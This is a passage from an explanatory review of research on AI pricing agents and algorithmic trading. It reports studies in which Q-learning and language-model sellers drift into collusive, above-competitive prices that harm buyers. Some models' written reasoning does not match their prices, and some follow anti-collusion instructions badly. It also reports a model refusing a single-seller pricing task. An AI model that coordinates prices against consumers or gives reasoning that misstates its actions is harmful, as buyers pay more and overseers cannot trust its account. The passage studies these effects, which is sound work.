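Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported that in about half of their sessions both agents were playing a best response to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test let an agent depart from its learned strategy at only one step at a time. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because a plan that can change at every step would make the equations nonlinear. Differences in training may also matter. In the audit, the best plan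 gained 10.4% instead of 17.5% when five pairs were trained with the original stopping rule, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

The agents miss these gains partly because of how they explore. Once most of its choices follow the table, an agent usually experiments with a different price just once, then returns to the price with the highest estimated value. The agents therefore try many one-off cuts, which do badly, but very few of the sustained campaigns that could do well.

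Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, defend their interpretation by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if the agents keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are just missing an opportunity to earn more. In this paper they simulated two sellers of identical goods that cost $1 to supply and that customers would buy for up to $2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always settled at about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory charged high prices only when they gave future profits enough weight. If the high prices came from a failure to learn, they should also have appeared when agents had no memory or gave future profits little weight.

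Calvano and colleagues also respond to the finding that agents punish price rises. They point out that some textbook strategies for collusion do the same, because they call for retaliation after any departure from the expected price. But they admit that it is puzzling for agents to learn such a response by trial and error.

Their experiments make it hard to dismiss retaliation altogether, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that it may discourage simple price cuts. But the audit is more informative about what each agent represents. An agent can stop undercutting because one number in its table has become smaller than another, as in the worked example. The agent needs neither a general rule about punishment nor information about why profits fell.

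### High prices without a view of the rival

The agents in the 2020 experiment receive their rival's last price. Prices can also rise when sellers don't observe each other at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows this with agents that have no memory and see only their own profits.

Suppose each of the two download shops may charge only $4 or $6. As before, each earns $36 a day if both charge $6 and $32 if both charge $4. If only one shop charges $4, it earns $40 and the other earns $24. So $4 is more profitable whatever the other shop charges. Each shop's agent stores just two numbers, its estimates of the daily profit at $4 and at $6.

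Both shops start at $6, and each agent's estimate for that price settles near $36. Occasionally an agent tries $4 and earns $40, so its estimate for $4 rises until the agent switches to that price. This cuts the other shop's profit to $24, and its agent soon switches too. Both shops then earn only $32, and their agents' estimates for $4 fall towards that figure. The estimates for $6 remain well above $32 because the agents rarely try that price. Once the estimates for $4 fall below those for $6, both agents return to $6 at nearly the same time.

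Each agent compares its profit when both shops charge $6 with its profit when both charge $4. An agent that changes its price alone never faces this choice. The two agents' estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time because each agent's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. It requires no threat, and the agents experiment independently.

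Better design can prevent the cycle, which disappears if the agents revise their estimates for both prices at the same speed. Calvano and colleagues add that it occurs only when there is little random exploration. But a regulator who looked only for retaliation might overlook such an agent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a paper on Q-learning sellers, warns that tests for punishment can miss high prices of the kind it describes.

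Sellers can also reach high prices by misunderstanding their customers. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study sellers who fit a line to their own past prices and sales, leaving out rivals' prices, and then charge the price that would maximize profit if that line were correct. Baek and colleagues say many firms use methods like this because the methods are simpler than Q-learning.

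One of the download shops might fit such a line. If its rival stays at $4, each $1 it adds to its price loses two sales, so its line gives sales of 16 minus twice the price. The best price on that line is $4, the competitive price. But if the rival's price has always risen and fallen with its own, each $1 increase has lost the shop only one sale, because the rival's increase sent a customer back. The line is then 12 minus the price, and the best price is $6, the monopoly price. The shop wrongly concludes that its customers don't care much about price, because they stayed when they had nowhere cheaper to go.

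This error is called omitted-variable bias. It arises only if prices move together, and Baek and colleagues show that prices can start moving together without any coordination. Each seller in their model first tries random prices independently of the others. If the sellers' average starting prices are similar and all lie on the same side of the competitive price, later adjustments push every price in the same direction, and the resulting correlation persists. Prices then end up above the competitive level and can reach the monopoly level. The effect also appeared in simulations calibrated to the Greater Boston rental market.

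It is less clear how long sellers would keep making this mistake. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that prices become competitive if sellers who ignore their rivals experiment enough and never stop. They also find that a seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who doesn't. So sellers have a reason to adopt a better model, and once they all do, prices fall to the competitive level. But a seller whose profits are already well above the competitive level may see no reason to check its model.

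Real markets often lie between these extremes. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated an electricity market in which each power generator's agent saw its own output, its own profit and the public prices. The agents could not work out each other's bids from this information, but in some cases they still learned to keep profits above the competitive level, with signs of tacit collusion.

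### Petrol stations in Germany

None of these simulations shows that buyers have paid more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning is also very slow. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years.

Newer methods can reach high prices faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) put more advanced agents in the same kind of market. Q-learning revises one estimate at a time, but these agents use neural networks, so what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes. In 36% of the simulations, they had also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Six years is still a long time for a company to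 wait, although it could do some of the training in simulations beforehand.

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, explain how the team identified likely users in a shorter article with the same title (2023). The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and the local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

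Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters was encouraging adoption. Such encouragement can lead a station to adopt the software for reasons that have little to do with its local market. They estimate that adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%.

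The increase depended on local competition. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local rival. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Margins in markets where all had adopted it were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had, according to Clark and Ershov. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, a station without rivals should have gained too, and so should one that adopted it alone.

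Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price-matching strategies. According to Frick, the high margins took about two years to develop, which suggests that the software needed time to learn.

This is good evidence that drivers paid more, but it can't show how the software produced the higher prices. A simple price-matching rule would also respond immediately to a price cut, and after the audit it would be unwise to infer a punishment strategy from such a pattern. The researchers don't know which stations shared a supplier and had no access to the software's code. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software companies or petrol brands. The stations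 would not have needed the explicit agreements that competition law mainly targets.

### What the agents had information about

For the simulated agents, the four kinds of knowledge from the download shops can be checked against what each agent receives and stores:

| What the agent might know | Q-learner in Calvano and colleagues | Agent in Banchio and Mantegazza | Seller in Baek and colleagues |
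|---|---|---|---|
| Its own act | Its last price | The price with the highest estimate | All its past prices |
| The joint outcome | Both last prices, but no competitive price | Nothing about the rival's price | Nothing about rivals' prices |
| That the outcome is harmful | Only its own profit | Only its own profit | Only its own sales |
| That the developer does not want it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

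The Q-learner has the most information about the joint outcome, but Frick points out that Q-learning treats the available prices as an unordered set. Its table has separate entries for $1.47 and $1.78, but nothing in it indicates which is higher. If the researchers had replaced the 15 prices with 15 colors, the agent would have learned in essentially the same way.

The agent also has no competitive price to compare its own with. Calvano and colleagues calculated the competitive price before the experiment, because they needed it to choose the range of prices, but they did not give it to the agents. A researcher with both tables might in principle work backwards to the profits at each pair of prices and use those to calculate the competitive price, but many of the estimates are too poor for this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that estimates for rarely visited states often still had their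 initial values or reflected only a few trials.

The agent's table carries some information about its partner's reactions. After an agent is forced to cut its price, it often keeps the price low in the next period, even though its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues argue that the agent must therefore be anticipating the punishment. Its response to what the partner is about to do is useful, but it is tied to that partner and fails with a new partner whose table is different.

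The table does not represent buyers. When both prices rise from $1.47 to $1.78, the share of potential customers who buy nothing grows from 6% to 17%, and the rest pay 31 cents more. The only effect of this that the agent observes is its profit rising from 22.3 cents to 32.3 cents. The seller in Baek and colleagues does record its falling sales, but it cannot tell from them whether customers bought nothing or bought from someone else.

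The training also includes no information about whether the developer wants collusion. Calvano and colleagues rewarded the agents for profit and didn't tell them whether to collude.

The software at the German petrol stations may have had much more information. Clark and Ershov report that, according to its developers, such software can take in competitors' prices, sales volumes, costs and market conditions. A program with this information could perhaps estimate a competitive price and detect that its own price was higher. It is not known whether any did, because the developers disclose little about how their algorithms work.

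## Pricing agents that put the coordination into words

Pricing agents that run on large language models write down what they plan to do and why, which provides evidence that a Q-learner's table of numbers cannot. Some write that they want to avoid a price war or cooperate with the other seller. An agent that writes this seems to have some information about what the sellers do together, so the case may not fully meet the condition that no agent represents the collective outcome. How far it falls short depends on what the agent represents and how accurately its words reflect this.

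### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) put language models in Calvano and colleagues' market, where a unit costs $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. In the main experiment, two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods.

Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profit. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer program. Because GPT-4 keeps no memory between periods, each agent also wrote down its plans and insights, which it received back in the next period.

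Every agent's top priority was to maximize the user's profit in the long run. In half of the 42 runs, the instructions also included a reminder not to do anything that undermines profitability (the profit prompt). In the other half, they included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more (the undercutting prompt). Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

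Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were higher with the profit prompt, which brought the sellers close to the monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues asked 20 new agents with each prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, and all of them answered yes, so the difference in prices didn't come from what the agents knew about customers.

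Unlike Q-learning agents, the language models did this without training in the market. A newer model did it too. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues used software that compares the meanings of sentences, and it placed 221 of the 239 closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. One agent planned to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins".

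To test whether a sentence like this affects the price, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 3.9 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. The researchers also erased the agent's insights in both tests, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

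The words therefore have some influence, but they explain only a small part of the high prices. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, and 3.9 cents is much less than the 22-cent gap between $1.69 and the competitive price. The planted sentences also had less effect on agents with the profit prompt, raising their prices by 2 cents instead of 5.8. Fish and colleagues infer that these agents were already disposed to avoid price wars, although they rarely wrote about them.

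It is also unclear whether a price cut would have started a war. With the profit prompt, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 0.2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is very mild. These figures come from ordinary price changes, and a large deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. The agents may have picked up their worry about price wars from business writing in their training data rather than from their rival's behavior. If the war would never have come, an agent that expects it has a false belief about its rival, not knowledge of how the high price is sustained.

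### Nine models, some without a cooperative word

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran a similar market with nine language models, each competing against copies of itself for 300 rounds. All nine were tested in markets with two sellers, and eight were also tested with three. Each agent saw the sellers' last prices and its own total profit so far, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price.

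The profit index again runs from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). The last column below compares the agents' stated aims with their pricing, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no match).

| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Mismatch between words and prices, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
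| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.35 |

Mistral, Qwen and Llama are open models, which anyone can download and run. The three open models not listed here also scored below zero. Llama even set its prices below cost, perhaps partly because the instructions did not include the cost per unit.

The two Claude models wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. The open models used no cooperative language, and most of them competed fiercely. Mistral 7B is harder to interpret because it never wrote about cooperation but still scored above zero.

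The measure of stated aims is crude. Lee and Park used keywords to sort each round's reasoning into competitive, cooperative or neutral. They counted a price as cooperative if it was above the rival's previous price, competitive if below, and neutral if about the same. They then compared how often each category occurred in the reasoning and in the prices over the 300 rounds. Two agents that both stayed at $1.90 would count as neutral, even though they were charging almost the monopoly price. Similar frequencies also don't show that an agent's words and price agreed in any particular round.

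The two-seller scores are probably too high as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one version of the instructions, but a score above 1 should be impossible because no pair of prices earns more than the monopoly profit. The likely cause is that the paper's appendix gives the competitive and monopoly profits as 18.3 and 31.6 cents per potential customer, while the demand formula gives 22.3 and 33.7 cents. With the formula's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about 0.79, GPT-5 about 0.30 and Mistral 7B about −0.14, which is slightly below the competitive level.

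The appendix's profits for three sellers are nearly correct, so the hard case now depends on those runs. Mistral's score of 0.10 corresponds to a price 4 or 5 cents above the competitive $1.37. It scored 0.18 in three runs whose instructions mentioned only profit, and 0.02 in three runs whose instructions also mentioned the benefits of cutting prices. The effect is small and comes from very few runs, but it is enough to justify asking what we could learn about such an agent from the missing words.

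### Words without knowledge, and knowledge without words

There are at least three possible explanations for the absence of coordination keywords in the Mistral agents' text. The agents may have had no information about coordination and gradually raised prices by following each other's last prices, much as sellers did in the simulations of simpler algorithms. They may have predicted, without writing it down, that the others would follow a price increase. Or they may have written this in words that were not on the keyword list. The text alone can't show which explanation is right, but because Mistral is an open model, a researcher could train a probe to look in its activations for a prediction of the rivals' next prices.

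An agent's instructions can be a misleading guide to what it knows. Agents with the profit prompt had not been told that a lower price sells more, and someone who read only their instructions might have assumed they didn't know this. GPT-4 showed that it did when asked a single question about undercutting.

Cooperative words can mislead too. A language model is trained on a lot of text about pricing, so it can produce a sensible business reason whether or not that reason led to the price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents' pricing can change greatly while their written reasoning looks no more or less collusive. The experiment with planted sentences is stronger evidence than a plan that matches the price, because it tested how changing the words affected what the agent did. But it shows only that an agent can act on such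 a sentence when it has one, not that the same consideration influenced the agent when it wrote nothing about it.

### Patience, information and rivals

If agents keep prices high because they expect their rival to react, prices should fall when the agents have no reason to care about the reaction or cannot see it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with agents running a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled at an average price of $1.80. Two that valued only current profits settled at $1.47, the competitive price. A pair with one of each settled at $1.62.

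A weaker instruction had a different effect. When Fish and colleagues used an undercutting prompt that also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices stayed at about $1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Perhaps an agent has to ignore the future altogether before it stops planning around its rival's reaction.

Hiding information had a clearer effect. When one of Keppo and colleagues' agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average price fell to $1.58. That agent wrote that it would be cautious and leave its price unchanged, and it did not follow its rival's attempts to raise prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a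 new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices. So the same model can have very different information about the joint outcome, depending on how its owner sets it up.

Differences between the sellers' algorithms can also prevent coordination. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, they did not reach a stable price within 1,000 periods. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above when it continued to learn. The language model wrote that it was holding its price to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner could not infer that intention from the price.

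*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers ran Anthropic's Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought them. The figure was 72% with Google's Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers that ran OpenAI's GPT earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

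Mixing these models did not reliably lower profits. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to raise prices in mixed markets, but it earned less there than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Not every seller needs the same information. One model can lead prices up, while the others need only find that pricing slightly below it is profitable.

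More sellers make coordination slower, although it may survive longer than Keppo and colleagues conclude. They compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the increases in larger markets are bigger than they report:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% |
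| Three | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five | $1.31 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of their size. Five never settled, and the figure given for them is the lowest price any of them charged in the final period, so the typical price was probably higher. An outsider that doesn't coordinate may be more disruptive than another copy of the same model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) added a seller that drew its prices at random from around the old competitive level. The two language-model sellers then cut their prices from $1.73 with the profit prompt to about $1.33, slightly below the new competitive price.

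### Telling the agents not to collude

A developer could also tell the agents not to collude. The results range from a complete collapse in prices to an increase. Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to GPT-5-mini agents without explaining how to avoid collusion. Two patient agents that had been charging $2.31, well above the monopoly price, then charged $1.04, barely more than cost.

These agents could evidently connect the word "collusion" with their own prices, since the instruction changed what they charged. But they went far below $1.47, which is about what a seller should charge if it competes without colluding. They seem to have understood that they should charge less, but not what the competitive price was.

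In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a small DeepSeek model charged $1.67 when told only to maximize profit and $1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. Its profit fell, so the higher price left both sellers and customers worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction. The small model had been told what its developer wanted, but it apparently could not work out which price would comply.

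Other attempts to reduce collusion had partial success or none. When Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was monitoring the market, an index based on prices fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. *Institutional AI* (2026) is about agents that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that a ban written into their instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did.

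### Expecting a reaction and recognizing a harm

An agent that writes about price wars expects its rival to react to a price cut. Bichler and colleagues likewise say that agents may pass up a profitable undercut because it would lower the rival's future prices. This expectation is information about the joint outcome, and it is more general than anything in a Q-learner's table because a language model can apply it to a market it has never seen.

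But it is information about the seller's own future. One GPT-4 agent wrote in its plan that a price war "could eventually erode profits", and the DeepSeek agents give the same reason. The harm they describe is a fall in prices, which would benefit buyers. An agent can reason this way for 300 periods without considering how the high price affects anyone else.

Language models do have general information about that harm. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested several models in a market with only one seller. In two of three runs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue, explaining in one case that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". The model was objecting to harming buyers rather than to coordination, since there was no rival to collude with. In another test, ChatGPT running GPT-4 said it would not help a merchant collude, and called fixing prices with competitors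 unethical and in many places illegal.

To recognize the harm while setting prices, an agent would have to apply this general information to its own market and realize that its price was above the competitive level and that buyers were paying the difference. When Keppo and colleagues gave their model the demand formula, 88 of its 100 answers were within 5% of the competitive price. In the pricing experiments, however, the agents had neither the formula nor a measure of buyers' losses.

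| What the agent might know | GPT-4 in Fish and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Lee and Park | Mistral 7B in Lee and Park | GPT-5-mini told not to collude in Keppo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own act | Its last 100 prices | Its last price | Its last price | Its last 100 prices |
| The joint outcome | Both sellers' prices and sometimes a stated fear of price wars, but no competitive price | All sellers' last prices and a stated wish to cooperate, but no competitive price | All sellers' last prices, with no stated wish to cooperate | Both sellers' prices, but no competitive price |
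| That the outcome is harmful | General information about collusion, with no sign that it applied this to its prices | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| That the developer does not want it | Nothing about collusion, only an instruction to maximize profit | Nothing about collusion, only an instruction to maximize profit | Nothing about collusion, only an instruction to maximize profit | An explicit instruction |

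The last row records only the instructions of whoever set up the agent, and whose intent should count is a separate question. The instructions may leave out something that person cares about. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks the model beforehand whether it would. ChatGPT's answer would reassure this merchant, who might then tell a pricing agent only to maximize profit. If a competitor did the same, both could end up charging customers too much, even though they had checked beforehand.

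## Flash crashes and other fast cascades

Trading programs can do harm together within minutes, whereas pricing agents usually keep prices high for long enough that somebody could notice. In a flash crash, a price collapses and then largely recovers in less time than most people would need to find out what is happening. The most closely studied example hit American markets on 6 May 2010. The programs behind it followed fixed rules, unlike the Q-learners, which learned from rewards, and GPT-4, which wrote out plans.

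### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account and adds an analysis of trades in the E-mini market, where the fall began. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

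Investors were already nervous. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, mentions worsening economic news from Europe and says that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was designed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

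High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within thousandths of a second and avoid holding much at any time, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. These traders bought some of what the fund was selling, but soon began to sell as well. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares in the same companies, which carried the fall into the stock market. All this selling pushed the futures price down by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

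With few other buyers left, the fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Trading volume soared, partly because the same contracts kept changing hands, although high volume often means that buyers are easy to find. The fund's program set its speed by volume. A passage of the regulators' report reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program therefore sent orders faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones.

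The rule did not distinguish purchases by new buyers from resales of the same contracts, so the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands another four times within the minute. One sale then adds five trades to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of five, or 0.45 of a contract, in the next minute. If each contract changes hands another ten times, the program sells 0.99 of a contract for each one it sold before, so its own sales are almost enough to sustain its pace. It would still stop at 75,000 contracts, but it would get there much sooner.

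By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading if carrying out stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* gives the fall as 5.1% in 13 minutes and the rise as 6.4% in the next 23. One of the DeepMind paper's tests for structural risk requires a slow build-up, and these moves were much faster.

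Some individual shares fared far worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these orders came from ordinary people, including some who had placed stop orders to limit their losses. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those at less extreme prices, so someone whose stop order had sold at half price bore the loss. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

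### The dispute over causes

The fund's rule can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause. The regulators' preliminary findings, covered in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, describe a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. If it completed the order in that time, it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The rule was the same during the fall and the recovery, but other traders' willingness to buy had changed.

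CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, denied that the order was to blame. It said that market sentiment was evident well before the order, that the program sold in small quantities, and that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The percentage is a weak comparison because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. The order is better compared with the number of contracts that other traders were prepared to hold. The fast traders and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 6,000 between them.

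Researchers also disagree about how the fund sold. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data company Nanex, which argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. If so, it is harder to see how the fund drove the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They suspect that the usual trading between futures and shares broke down, so the futures market had to absorb more of the selling by itself. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people also doubted the regulators' account of the hot potato trading.

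In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have made the market look weaker than it was, but he was trying to profit from price movements, and there is no sign he wanted a crash.

Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit" for the crash. Kirilenko and his colleagues concluded in the 2014 version of their paper that the fast traders did not cause it but made it worse. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was already dropping. The 2017 version has the narrower claim that the relationship between prices and the fast traders' buying and selling stayed the same as on the previous three days. So an inspector watching the fast traders' programs on 3, 4 and 5 May would have seen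 much the same behavior that helped to deepen the crash on the 6th.

### How a small fall becomes a large one

A small model shows how ordinary reactions can add up to a crash. Suppose that bad news lowers a share's price by 1%. Some traders' programs sell when the price falls, and their sales lower it by a further g%. This second fall triggers more sales, which lower the price by g × g%, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total fall in per cent is

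1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 0.5 the total is 2%, and at g = 0.9 it is 10%. At g = 1, every round of sales causes another fall of 1%, and nothing in the model stops the decline. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. The price of the book about flies grew this way in the opposite direction, with each rise about 1.27 times the one before.

Nobody chooses g, because it depends on how many traders use such a program. If each of them responds to a 1% fall by selling enough to lower the price by another 0.01%, then g is 0.01 times the number of these traders.

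| Traders who sell when the price falls | g | Total fall after 1% of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 60 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 95 | 0.95 | 20% |

Adding ten traders barely changes the size of the fall when there are already 50, but doubles it when there are 80. A trader who tested her own program would find that it moves the price by a hundredth of a percent, and she would correctly judge that to be harmless.

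She couldn't find the number of similar programs by watching the market either. Traders in the E-mini could see completed trades and the waiting orders close to the current price, but not who had placed them. More importantly, they couldn't see the orders that other programs would send only if the price fell, which are the orders that determine g. She could estimate g from earlier falls, but the estimate would be reliable only if the same kinds of traders were in the market today.

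The number of buyers matters as much as the number of sellers. If half the buyers leave, each sale moves the price about twice as far, so 50 traders produce a g of 1 instead of 0.5. This may be why a market that had absorbed plenty of selling in the morning could not do so at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May. It also explains how a pause of only five seconds could help, since the pause interrupts the rounds of selling and gives buyers time to come back.

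Thin markets are especially vulnerable. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 flash crashes in the trading records of a Bitcoin futures contract from June 2020 to December 2024, or about one every five or six weeks. Each was a fall of more than 3% within five minutes that soon reversed by at least half. The paper also simulates such crashes with market makers that cancel their offers once prices swing too much. Each withdrawal leaves fewer buyers, which makes the next swing larger and leads more market makers to withdraw. The simulation can't establish that real market makers behaved this way.

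### Knight Capital's faulty server

A program can also disrupt a market on its own. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on the eight servers that handled its customers' orders, but one server never received it. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server activated an old piece of code that the firm had stopped using years earlier. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, this code was meant to send small orders until it had filled the customer's order. An earlier change had disconnected it from the count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders. Within about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

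Other firms' programs took the opposite side of these trades, but Knight's losses did not depend on any unusual combination of rules. Updating one server would have prevented them, and inspecting that server could have revealed the fault. Knight's program had lost track of its own trades, whereas the fund's program in 2010 tracked its own sales but not their effect on the market.

Knight had information that its program lacked. Before the market opened, one of the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old code, but nobody acted on them. When staff later responded to the malfunction, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls on its orders.

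### Language models in a falling market

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 couldn't read the news or judge whether a price made sense. A language model can do both, so it might steady a falling market by refusing to sell. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first showed each model 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and asked whether it would buy, sell or hold. Each description gave recent prices, the agent's position of 300 shares, and whether it was losing money.

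When there was no news, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. After a fall, Gemini often bought more if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a share that is always worth $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. A program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes sells about 733 a second, so the price has to fall by about $9.17 before value traders buy that many. In the simulation, it fell 9.2%, close to the size of the 2010 crash in the main share indices. A smaller program, which sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, lowers the price by only 2.6%.

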